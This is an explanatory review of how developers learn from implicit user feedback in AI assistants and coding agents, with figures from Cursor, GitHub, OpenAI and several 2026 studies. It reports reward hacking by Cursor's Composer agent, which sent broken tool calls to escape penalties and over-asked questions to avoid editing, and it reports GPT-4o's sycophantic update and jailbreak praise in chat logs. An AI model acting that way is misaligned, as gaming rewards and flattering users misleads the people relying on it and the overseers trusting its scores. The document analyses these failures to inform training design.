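Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up message in their conversations, which is more thorough than marking only the obvious cases. However, their LMSYS conversations came from the 77 in which the earlier study had found feedback. Among these, 43 of 74 first follow-ups (58%) contained feedback. Adding the 146 conversations in which the earlier study found none lowers the share to 43 of 220, or about 20%. That is close to Peng and colleagues' 18%, even though the two studies used different collections and judges.

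This correction doesn't work for the 34 WildChat conversations, which Liu and colleagues chose at random. Their annotation table lists 165 cases of feedback in 179 follow-up messages (92%) from these conversations. Nearly half of these messages came at the fifth turn or later, so a few long conversations may dominate the result.

#### Turn counts that don't add up

The table's numbers are also inconsistent. For LMSYS, the stated total is 227 annotated messages, but the counts for the individual turns add up to 148. For WildChat, the stated total is 206, but the counts add up to 179. The two stated totals sum to 433, while the total in the text is 443.

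The share of messages with feedback depends on which total is used. In LMSYS, the 106 messages with feedback are 72% of 148 but 47% of 227. In WildChat, the share falls from 92% to 80% with the larger total.

The appendix's figures are also inconsistent. Its scores for detecting feedback imply that either 67% or 84% of the messages contain it, depending on the prompt, although both prompts should have been tested on the same messages. Its scores for classifying messages as positive, negative or no feedback imply that only about a quarter contain feedback. The claim of "more than half" may hold for the long conversations in this sample, but these numbers can't support it as a general rate.

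#### Definitions and filters

Peng and colleagues used a stricter standard, instructing their language model, gpt-oss-120b, to rely only on strong and explicit evidence and to treat a plain follow-up question as neutral. This excludes many requests for clarification and some rephrasings. Those two kinds make up 61 of the 101 cases in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' manual count.

Peng and colleagues read 200 of the classified messages themselves and found that about 14% of the neutral ones were relevant follow-up questions and the rest were new requests. Counting all those questions as feedback would raise the total from 18% to between 29% and 30%.

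Before counting, they also removed some conversations, including any that needed images or running code, so the conversation about the sales chart would have been excluded. They dropped queries of fewer than five words too. If they applied that rule to follow-up messages, they would have removed "Thank you!" and "label the y-axis".

The instructions for the later, larger dataset let the labeling model look at the answer when the user's message was unclear. The model could record positive engagement if the answer seemed good, or a rejection if it seemed poor. These labels reflect the model's opinion of the answer, so they shouldn't count as evidence of what the user thought.

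Together, these studies suggest that about a fifth to a third of follow-up messages contain feedback, depending mostly on how one classifies clarifications and next steps. Nearly all of that feedback is negative.

### OpenAI's good and bad interactions

OpenAI's own measure, by contrast, found more satisfaction than dissatisfaction. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts and took one user message from each. A classifier then checked the user's next message, if there was one, for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and labelled the interaction Good, Bad or Unknown. Good interactions outnumbered Bad ones by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one by July 2025.

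ChatGPT's consumer users may differ from the people who took up WildChat's free access, and they may have been more satisfied. But that alone seems unlikely to explain why WildChat has 17 negative messages for each positive one, while ChatGPT has four positive for each negative. The classifiers probably also use different criteria for satisfaction. OpenAI does not disclose its classifier's prompt, so outsiders cannot check this.

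In the appendix, Chatterji and colleagues compare the classifier with thumbs ratings, using about 60,000 cases in which a user rated an answer and then wrote another message. Thumbs-up made up 86% of the ratings, but the cases labelled Unknown were split roughly evenly between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Since only 14% of all ratings were thumbs-down, the Unknown group can't have been larger than about 28%. The classifier must therefore have found satisfaction or dissatisfaction in at least about 72% of these messages, whereas Peng and colleagues' rules left 82% of theirs neutral. People who rate answers may also write more expressively, but a lower threshold for Good would explain much of the gap.

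In the same comparison, the labels follow the ratings only loosely. The next message was 9.5 times as likely to be Good as Bad after a thumbs-up, and about equally likely to be either after a thumbs-down. In a sample of 1,000 rated answers with no Unknown labels, the 860 with a thumbs-up would therefore get about 82 Bad labels, and the 140 with a thumbs-down about 70. More than half of the Bad labels would belong to answers that the user had rated positively.

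People find the task hard too. Three annotators labelled 149 WildChat messages for OpenAI, and pairs of them reached an average $\kappa$ of only 0.20, compared with 0.66 for judging whether a message was related to work. Agreement between the classifier and the annotators' majority label was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.27). The annotators saw the user's messages but not the assistant's answer, which probably made their job harder. Chatterji and colleagues kept the classifier, arguing that satisfaction is inherently difficult to infer from text.

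The ratio's rise from three to more than four could still reflect a real improvement, if the classifier's errors stayed the same. But the ratio also depends on the topic. It was above seven for self-expression, which includes chat and personal reflection, 2.7 for technical help, and 1.7 for images and other media. A shift towards casual conversation would raise the overall ratio even if the answers got no better.

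### Dissatisfaction that users don't express

The most direct way to test what a follow-up message reveals is to compare it with the user's own report of how they felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to pick out the user messages that came directly after such an answer, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages.

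The score is roughly the average precision going down the software's list from the most suspicious message to the least. Random guessing scores 17.8% and a perfect ranking 100%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% from the follow-up message alone. A small model trained for the task scored 33%, but it scored 32% when given only the assistant's answer, so the user's reaction added almost nothing for that model.

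Context can help or mislead a classifier. When GPT-5.1 was given the assistant's answer and the follow-up message, its score fell to 20%. One user replied with a single line of code after the assistant explained how to build a search function. The GPT-based classifier classified the change of subject as dissatisfaction, but the user had not marked the answer. Another user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and replied to the result with one word, "SHORTER". That is plainly a complaint, but the word means little without the earlier messages.

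One method for finding unusual messages improved from 20% to 33% when it could compare each message with the user's previous one, so a sudden change in how someone writes may be informative. However, the dataset is small, and messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data, which may have helped the trained models.

Other users stay quiet because they haven't noticed a problem or aren't sure of it. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants read answers that contained an error and could write follow-up requests. They named the error in 38% of cases, or 30% when the assistant had asked clarifying questions. At the end of the study, participants said which errors they had noticed, suspected or missed. They had named 72% of the errors they noticed, but only 1% of those they suspected and 4% of those they missed. The figure for suspected errors is uncertain because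 people may remember a suspicion they didn't have at the time. Even so, about two thirds of all the errors produced no complaint that a developer could extract.

Long conversations can also contain errors that are not apparent from the transcript. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study in which people reported on their own conversations with language models, describes a participant who wrote 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The participant wrote in a private note that about 10% of the content was inaccurate, but nothing in the transcript indicated this.

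### Conversations that end after one answer

Two thirds of the LMSYS conversations have no follow-up message, so none of these methods work on them. The user with the sales table might have left because the chart was perfect, because it was useless, or because something interrupted them.

*MonitrLLM* gives a rough estimate of how many failures leave no follow-up message. Its participants wrote at least one follow-up in 61.5% of conversations and reported a failure in 30% of those. They also reported a failure in 12% of the conversations that ended after one answer. Out of 100 conversations, that makes about 18 failures with a follow-up and 5 without, so about one reported failure in five had no follow-up. Participants wrote follow-ups in 80% of conversations about coding but only 31% of those about brainstorming, so a dataset of follow-ups overrepresents programmers' problems.

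Developers who look for corrections only in the user's next message will also miss some. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) asked people how they usually correct mistakes in a chat. Nearly all (94%) said they send a follow-up message, but 71% also copy and change an earlier prompt, 35% edit an earlier message directly and 24% start again. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 17 people, so they are no guide to how common each habit is. But when a user starts again, a rephrasing can become the first message of a new conversation, where it looks like a first request unless someone links the two conversations.

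*Feedback by Design* (2026), based on interviews with 16 users, found similar behaviour when repeated attempts failed. Some restarted the conversation, and others took the problem to a different assistant. The inexperienced users often gave up. Several hadn't known they could give feedback, and some said ChatGPT had never asked them for any.

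## What users do with an answer: accepting, editing, leaving and returning

A user who is happy with a chart may download it without replying, and one who has given up may close the window. Developers can record these actions when they happen inside the product. But users act for their own purposes, so each action has several possible explanations.

| Action | What it measures | How soon it arrives | What else could cause it |
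|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggested line of code | Whether the suggestion looked useful | Seconds | Habit, or a plan to accept it and then change it |
| Stopping an agent while it works | Whether the user wanted it to continue | Seconds to minutes | A mistake in the user's own request |
| Keeping or deleting an edit | Whether the work was still there at a later check | Minutes to months | Nobody read it, or the project changed direction |
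| Correcting a draft | What the user changed, and how much | Minutes | New information, or personal taste |
| Continuing or leaving a conversation | Whether the user wrote again | Seconds to hours | A missing detail can prompt a reply, and a complete answer can end the conversation |
| Coming back another day | Whether the product as a whole was worth using again | Days or weeks | Habit, a deadline, or an employer's choice of software |

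Later signals are usually closer to what the developer cares about. A line of code can look right when the user accepts it and fail an hour later. But the user and the model do many other things during that hour, so it is harder to tell what caused the failure. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time a later signal arrives.

### Accepting a suggestion: Cursor Tab

The best documented case is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. The number of feedback signals must be smaller, because programmers can only accept or reject the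 suggestions they see.

Cursor trains Tab with reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of its reward rule, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Showing the suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. For any other threshold $t$, the rewards would be $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection. If rejections had no penalty, the model would do best by always suggesting something. If the reward were the acceptance rate alone, it would do best by suggesting only the safest completions, such as a closing bracket. Cursor's actual rule also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

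An alternative is to leave the model alone and filter its output. According to Jain, GitHub's Copilot did this in 2022 with a small separate model that calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the main model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it used a policy gradient, which estimates how to change the weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward $J$:

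$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is what the model does and $R$ is the reward. Each accepted suggestion raises the probability of similar suggestions in similar code, and each rejected one lowers it.

The formula averages over actions by the current model. After an update, the old log contains too many suggestions of the kind the new model makes less often and too few of the kind it makes more often. Cursor therefore releases the updated model to users and collects new data for the next step, a process that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

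The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would make 790, and users would accept about 303. The benefit to programmers is fewer interruptions, since they would see about 487 unwanted suggestions instead of 700. The total reward under the simplified rule would rise from 50 to about 106.

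GitHub reports a similar pattern for a competing feature, Copilot's next edit suggestions, in live tests that compared each new release with the version then in use.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |

The last column multiplies the other two, again treating them as relative changes. November was the best release by acceptance rate alone, but users accepted slightly fewer suggestions than before. GitHub deliberately made the May model offer fewer suggestions because developers had complained about getting too many.

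Unlike Cursor, GitHub describes using acceptance only to test finished candidate models. It trains the model on editing sessions recorded from internal volunteers, then on scores that a large reasoning model assigns using written criteria. Its first attempt used pull requests, which are code changes that programmers submit for a project to adopt. Pull requests show the finished change but omit abandoned attempts and moments when the right action was to do nothing, and the resulting model was too cautious to edit unfinished code.

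An acceptance rate also counts a closing bracket the same as a ten-line function. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore reports a second measure for Copilot's ordinary completions, the number of characters that users accept and keep. A new model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

### Retraining an agent every five hours

Cursor's Composer is a coding agent that carries out whole requests. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, and so Cursor also trains Composer on real use. One cycle has four steps:

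1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards and calculates new weights.
3. It runs the new version on a set of tests to catch anything that has become worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version in training. Even then the signal is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of data to make progress.

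In a live test of improvements to Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company published these figures itself in March 2026, without giving the number of users, the margin of error or how long an edit had to stay in the code to count. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. Composer's reward comes partly from its edits and users' responses to them, so the test measures something close to what the training optimised.

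Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so a broken call on a task Composer would probably fail avoided a likely penalty. Training makes penalised attempts less probable, which makes the discarded ones relatively more probable, and Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The missing penalty is enough to explain this behaviour, though Jackson and colleagues call it deliberate. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

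In the second case, Composer asked clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because the reward could not penalise code Composer hadn't written. Some questions are useful, since an agent that guesses at an ambiguous request may do an hour of unwanted work. But nothing in this reward discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the share, but did not publish the new formula.

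Tab's rule deliberately gave a reward of 0 for doing nothing, and the size of the penalty determined when doing nothing was the better choice. Composer's reward had made inaction safe by accident. Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training because real users are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. That only helps if users' displeasure lowers the reward. Their displeasure with the questions did not, and Cursor found the problem by watching a separate statistic.

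### What it means when code survives

An edit that a user keeps seems like better evidence than a suggestion they accept, because they have had time to change their mind. *SWE-chat* measured how much agent-written code developers keep, using almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to public logging. About 59% of the code ended up in a commit, a set of changes saved to the project's history. Users deleted about 30% before committing, and agents overwrote about 8%, typically after the user had objected. Users rewrote only about 3% by hand. They therefore deleted about ten times as much code as they corrected, but a deletion doesn't include a better version for a model to learn from.

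Users kept 65% of the agent's output when it wrote practically all of the committed code, compared with 56% when they wrote some of it themselves. The agent may have done better work when it wrote nearly everything, or users may have checked it less closely. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in those sessions, compared with 0.15 when users wrote some of the code. The projects may also have differed, but the result makes it hard to treat the higher share of code kept as a sign of higher quality.

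Whether code survives for months is no easier to interpret. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines that 2,802 pull requests had added to 215 projects, and compared agents' code with human code in 88 analyses. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. The result for Devin, an agent that works autonomously, depended on the method. When the researchers counted each line as independent evidence, Devin's lines changed sooner than human lines in 15 of the 22 analyses that compared code across projects. When they allowed for lines in the same project often changing together, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

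The same problem affects training on kept edits. If a programmer removes a feature in one commit, a thousand lines disappear because of one decision, which may have nothing to do with how well the agent wrote them.

### Correcting a draft

If the user with the sales table asks for a summary and then edits it by hand, the developer gets the assistant's text $y$ and the user's version $y'$. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that this pair contains three kinds of feedback:

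- The edited text is an example answer, so the model can learn to give $y'$ a higher probability.
- The edit implies that the user prefers $y'$ to $y$, so the two texts form a pair for DPO.
- The amount of editing is a cost. The usual measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn $y$ into $y'$.

Which of these works best depends on how people edit. Copying the edited text makes sense if the user fixes everything. But many users stop once a draft is good enough, leaving faults in $y'$ that the model would learn to copy. A preference pair still works in that case, because it only requires $y'$ to be better than $y$.

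Misra and colleagues tested this using a language model as the user. They gave it hidden preferences, such as bullet points for one type of document and a question-and-answer style for another. A thorough editor applied all of them, while a partial editor applied only some each time. After training on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, each model wrote 200 new texts for a thorough editor. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the model's text, so lower is better.

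| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited text as example answers | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

With partial edits, training on the example answers barely helped with summaries, as the theory predicts. Training on preference pairs worked well for emails, but when the edits were thorough, it produced worse summaries than no training. The combination did far better on summaries but gained nothing from partial edits to emails. Misra and colleagues did not test learning from the cost because it was too difficult to implement. Instead, they used the cost to choose among several trained models during the 200 test rounds, and the worst result from this method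 was about as good as the combination's.

An assistant can also learn from edits without any change to its weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare each draft with the user's edited version and write down a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points". When a similar document came up later, the software retrieved the relevant preferences and added them to the prompt. If the user changed almost nothing, the software kept the preference it had just used. This method required less editing than the alternatives in the study, and users could read and correct the stored preferences.

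Gao and colleagues also simulated the user with a language model. When they asked GPT-4 to edit a draft, it always made changes, even if the draft already met every preference, so they had to ask it first whether the draft needed editing. Real users are more likely to edit too little, leaving faults that are too much work to fix. Both studies treat an unedited draft as a success, but neither could test that assumption on real people.

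Edits show which part of an answer was the problem, which helps with credit assignment. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the passages they liked and disliked and explain why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each step produced a preference pair that differed in a single place. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary choices between two answers or on complete rewrites. Unlike these annotators, however, users who delete a sentence usually don't explain why.

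### Clicks, replies and departures

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) is an early comparison of explicit and implicit feedback, based on eBay's Spanish translations of English product titles. Users had given 148,000 star ratings to about 69,000 titles. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of these titles again, and their average scores had practically no correlation with the users' (−0.05). Users may have been rating the product, the photograph or their purchase. Training on the stars produced the same translation quality as training on randomly shuffled stars.

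Kreutzer and colleagues took the implicit feedback from searches. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, saw translated titles and clicked on one. The translation model was rewarded for each word in the clicked title that also appeared in the query. If the shopper had searched for a lock as "candado", the model learned to prefer that word to "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock.

| Training | Translation quality (BLEU) | Query words matched |
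|---|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.4 | 46.0% |
| Logged translations, no feedback | 34.4 | 63.2% |
| Logged translations and query words | 34.5 | 68.1% |

BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Nearly all the improvement in BLEU came from training on product titles, which required no feedback from users. The model mainly learned the shoppers' vocabulary from the feedback. This feedback was more useful than the star ratings, but much of its value came from the words of the query, and a click alone would have been less informative. Kreutzer and colleagues also had to combine this reward with ordinary training on translations, or the model would have learned to output only query words.

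In a conversation, the simplest signal is whether the user writes again. Pang, Roller and colleagues tested this signal in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), using 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had released to the public. They trained a small model to predict how a user would respond to a message. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the small model picked the one it predicted would get the best response. BlenderBot's own weights stayed the same.

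| Signal used to pick the reply | Lead over the original in human judgements | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| User writes again | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

The lead is the share of comparisons that the new reply won minus the share it lost. Picking replies that would keep the user writing did not improve the ratings and produced the most controversial messages. Picking replies that would get a long response improved the ratings but also made unfriendly messages more common. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chosen messages sometimes provoked people into answering, and a long response can be an angry one.

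The increases are less certain than they look in the table. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit a sample of 200 replies. If that was the sample size, unfriendly messages rose by seven replies. GPT-3.5 classified the replies and matched the researchers' labels more than 90% of the time, but its errors could still be about as numerous as the unfriendly messages.

Rewarding a model when the user wrote again also led it to ask more questions. The share of its replies that asked for information rose from 32.5% to 47.5%. Meta's later training on Love reactions made questions less common.

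Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages a user would write in the rest of the conversation, but they couldn't train a model that did this well. Much happens after any one message, so the message has little influence on the total. It has even less influence on whether the user comes back another day. A user who receives 50 answers in a week and returns the next week provides one signal for all 50, which is useful for comparing two versions of a product but not very useful for judging any single answer.

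### Longer tasks and later feedback

Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and to return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but "crisper", as they put it, because the user would judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. For the sales table, the outcome might be a finished report with every chart in place.

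Most turns with agents are still short. In *SWE-chat*, half of the turns with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 20 seconds or less, and only one in a thousand took longer than 55 minutes. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. An interruption gives feedback earlier than a verdict at the end and narrows down where the work went wrong.

Longer tasks would make Cursor's method harder to use. If an agent works for three hours and the user reviews the result twelve hours later, a developer who releases a new version every five hours could have released three since the task began. The feedback would no longer be on-policy, and the developer would have to release versions less often or correct for the difference between them. Credit assignment would also become harder, because one verdict would cover hundreds of tool calls. For Composer 2.5, Cursor has since added training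 with textual feedback, which can correct a particular part of the work.

Jackson and colleagues have not yet offered data to support the claim that feedback on finished work is of higher quality. Users can judge whether the parts of a report fit together when they have the complete report, which they can't do from a single edit. But a complete report takes longer to check, and approval from a user who read only the first page looks the same as approval from one who checked every figure.

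## Why users' signals mislead

More data reduces the effect of random noise in feedback, but it doesn't help with errors that push the model in the same direction every time. Four causes of such one-sided errors could each arise with the sales chart:

- The user can't see whether the answer is right. The chart looks convincing, but the script counted March twice.
- The user is polite. The chart is useless, and the user writes "thanks for trying" before leaving.
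- The user wants something the assistant shouldn't give, such as a chart that hides a bad quarter from investors, and complains when it refuses.
- The user prefers agreement. They believe sales are booming and give a thumbs-up to the answer that agrees, although most of the growth came from one large order.

### When the user can't see the result

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a model trains every night on its own work from that day. The experiments used simulated users and small open models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. In each run, the model attempted 30 tasks a day. A judge accepted some of the attempts as lessons, and overnight training made the model more likely to repeat them. Regular tests on other tasks measured its progress.

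The 127 runs, some of which lasted a simulated year, differed mainly in how the model's work was judged. Some runs used the true outcome of the task, some used the model's own assessment of its work, and others used a separate small model, here called the reader, which was given only the user's request and reaction. The reader's weights stayed fixed during a run, so the model in training could not change how the reader judged its work.

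One set of runs used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the customer. Success depends on the final state of the database, but the customer sees only the conversation. In one case, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer called the result perfect and thanked it. The reader correctly judged the thanks sincere, and the failed attempt became a lesson.

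Of the 444 conversations the reader accepted across six runs, only 89 (20%) had succeeded. In the other 80%, the agent failed but the customer thanked it. The reader also accepted only 10–20% of the real successes, which implies that between 8% and 17% of all conversations succeeded. Selecting the thanked conversations was therefore not much better than selecting at random.

After 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the larger model's exam score had fallen from 23% to 4%. It also fell from 23% to 13% in runs that learned only from true successes, so the failures that customers thanked it for can't explain the entire decline. About three quarters of those successes were on airline tasks, and the model became worse at other kinds of task. With only three runs per judge, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The clearest difference was on the airline tasks, where the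 model finished at 35% when it learned from true outcomes and at 2% when it learned from customers' reactions.

### How much a thank-you reveals

A short calculation shows why sincere thanks can be worthless as a training signal. Suppose an agent succeeds at a share $s$ of its tasks, and users thank it with probability $a$ after a success and $b$ after a failure. The share of thanked answers that succeeded then has the same form as the earlier formula for clicks on the thumbs buttons:

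$$\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b}.$$

If users can't tell success from failure, $a = b$, so these terms cancel and the share is $s$. A developer who trains on thanked answers then gets the same mix of good and bad work as one who picks answers at random, however many users there are.

More generally, the ratio of successes to failures among thanked answers is

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{a}{b},$$

so thanks are informative only to the extent that $a$ and $b$ differ. Before any training, Kongsilp had the reader judge 292 customer-service conversations and found very different rates for retail and airline tasks. The table applies them to an agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

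| Case | Approval after success ($a$) | Approval after failure ($b$) | Approved answers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can't tell the difference | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Retail tasks | 50% | 6% | 68% |
| Airline tasks | 6% | 30% | 5% |
| Users always recognise a failure | 50% | 0% | 100% |

On the airline tasks, approval was a sign of failure. Some of these tasks require the agent to refuse a request that breaks the airline's rules, and a customer who is refused may be less likely to say thanks. But the reader found approval in only 34 of the 292 conversations, so the rates are rough.

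The reliability of thanks also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If users thank it after half of its successes and a tenth of its failures, 98% of the thanked answers are successes for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, but only 36% are for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. Learning from thanks is therefore riskiest for weak agents, which have the most to learn.

### Polite reactions to failure

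Unlike the airline customers, who didn't know that the agent had failed, a polite user may know and still thank it for the effort. Kongsilp studied this with WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model searches for a product and buys it, and the simulated user sees the purchase. The exam score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the purchases match the requests. When purchases were judged by their true outcome, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there.

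An early version of the reader scored some polite messages as successes. One shopper asked for men's loafers, and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, and the reader gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence. In three of the five runs with this reader, the model learned from between one and three such attempts on the first night. Scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 by the next day and never recovered, because the model had mostly stopped buying anything.

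Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and discards it if it isn't. In a test on recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader mistook for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. However, the share of plain acceptances, such as "ok, thanks", that it recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%.

Four of the five runs with the new reader scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received only about two lessons a day, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline. The fifth run collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

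A larger reader might not solve the problem. A model with 32 billion weights labelled the training data for the later readers and wrote some of the difficult examples. When it labelled its own examples, it classified about half of the politely unhappy messages and half of the sarcastic ones as approval. Replacing the user's reaction with the model's own judgement didn't work either, as those runs averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two.

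#### How far failures explain the outcome

Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). A correlation of −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. The correlation weakens to −0.61 without the runs that used the true outcome, whose lessons contained no failures.

Part of this relationship is circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges. A model that has already collapsed can produce only failures, so any further lessons will be failures too. The first night offers better evidence, because every run began at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs that used a reader learned from a failure that night. Six of those seven finished between 0 and 3, while none of the other 13 collapsed.

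The results may not apply to large commercial assistants. All the models were small, and each comparison used only three to five runs. In the shop, the model mostly learned to press the button that completes a purchase, and a few bad lessons might do less harm to a more complex skill. Training also differed between runs, because the model could retry a failed task and learn from the difference only in the runs without true outcomes.

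The largest uncertainty is how real users behave. Kongsilp wrote the rules for the shop's simulated customers, who give up half the time when the model buys nothing, so we still don't know how often real people are polite about a failure. Kongsilp also built the improved reader after seeing how the earlier one failed, and its labelling guide contains an example almost identical to the loafers message, which makes its success in the shop less surprising. The customer-service runs are a fairer test because Kongsilp didn't design those customers.

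### Requests the assistant should refuse

A user who wants something harmful can judge an answer correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues looked for this in LMSYS and WildChat, the two public collections of conversations. They used an automatic toxicity score to compare random requests with requests that led to praise or complaints, taking 1,000 of each from both collections. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of them and found that users often praised the model for not refusing an improper request.

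In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model to ignore its safety rules (*jailbreaking*), and they praised harmful answers to encourage more of them. A developer who trained on this praise would be helping these users. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise were the clearest and most demanding on average, so much of the praise may have been for good answers to difficult questions. The many model testers in LMSYS probably explain some of the difference.

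Users' complaints can mislead when the model was right to refuse. Peng and colleagues built a reward model from 186,000 WildChat exchanges, using the users' reactions as labels. They used another language model to check the negative reactions and found about 572 complaints about justified refusals. Correcting these labels, only 0.3% of the data, greatly changed the reward model's score on a test of picking the better of two answers.

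| Reward model with 4 billion weights | Correct when the model should refuse | Correct when the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| With the corrected complaints | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the reward model was strongly biased against refusing, so it was nearly perfect on harmless requests but scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing on harmful ones. The correction improved it overall but also made it more likely to prefer a refusal when it should have preferred an answer.

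Such a large effect from so few examples is surprising, and they may not be the only reason for it. Leaving out a different processing step, which had added positive examples, also lowered the score on harmful requests, from 90.4% to 68.3%, so the score seems sensitive to changes in the data generally. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the comparison model was trained on the uncorrected complaints or without those examples.

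Refusals are too rare to explain most complaints. Liu and colleagues found that they made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. A developer could train on mostly valid complaints and still get a reward model that is wrong about refusals, because the few examples that involve them nearly all count against refusing.

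### A preference for agreement

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy after training on users' feedback is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update included a reward based on users' thumbs ratings, more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

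OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

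OpenAI did not catch the problem before the release. The model did well on automated tests, and the users who tried it in a small live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' positive response more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model.

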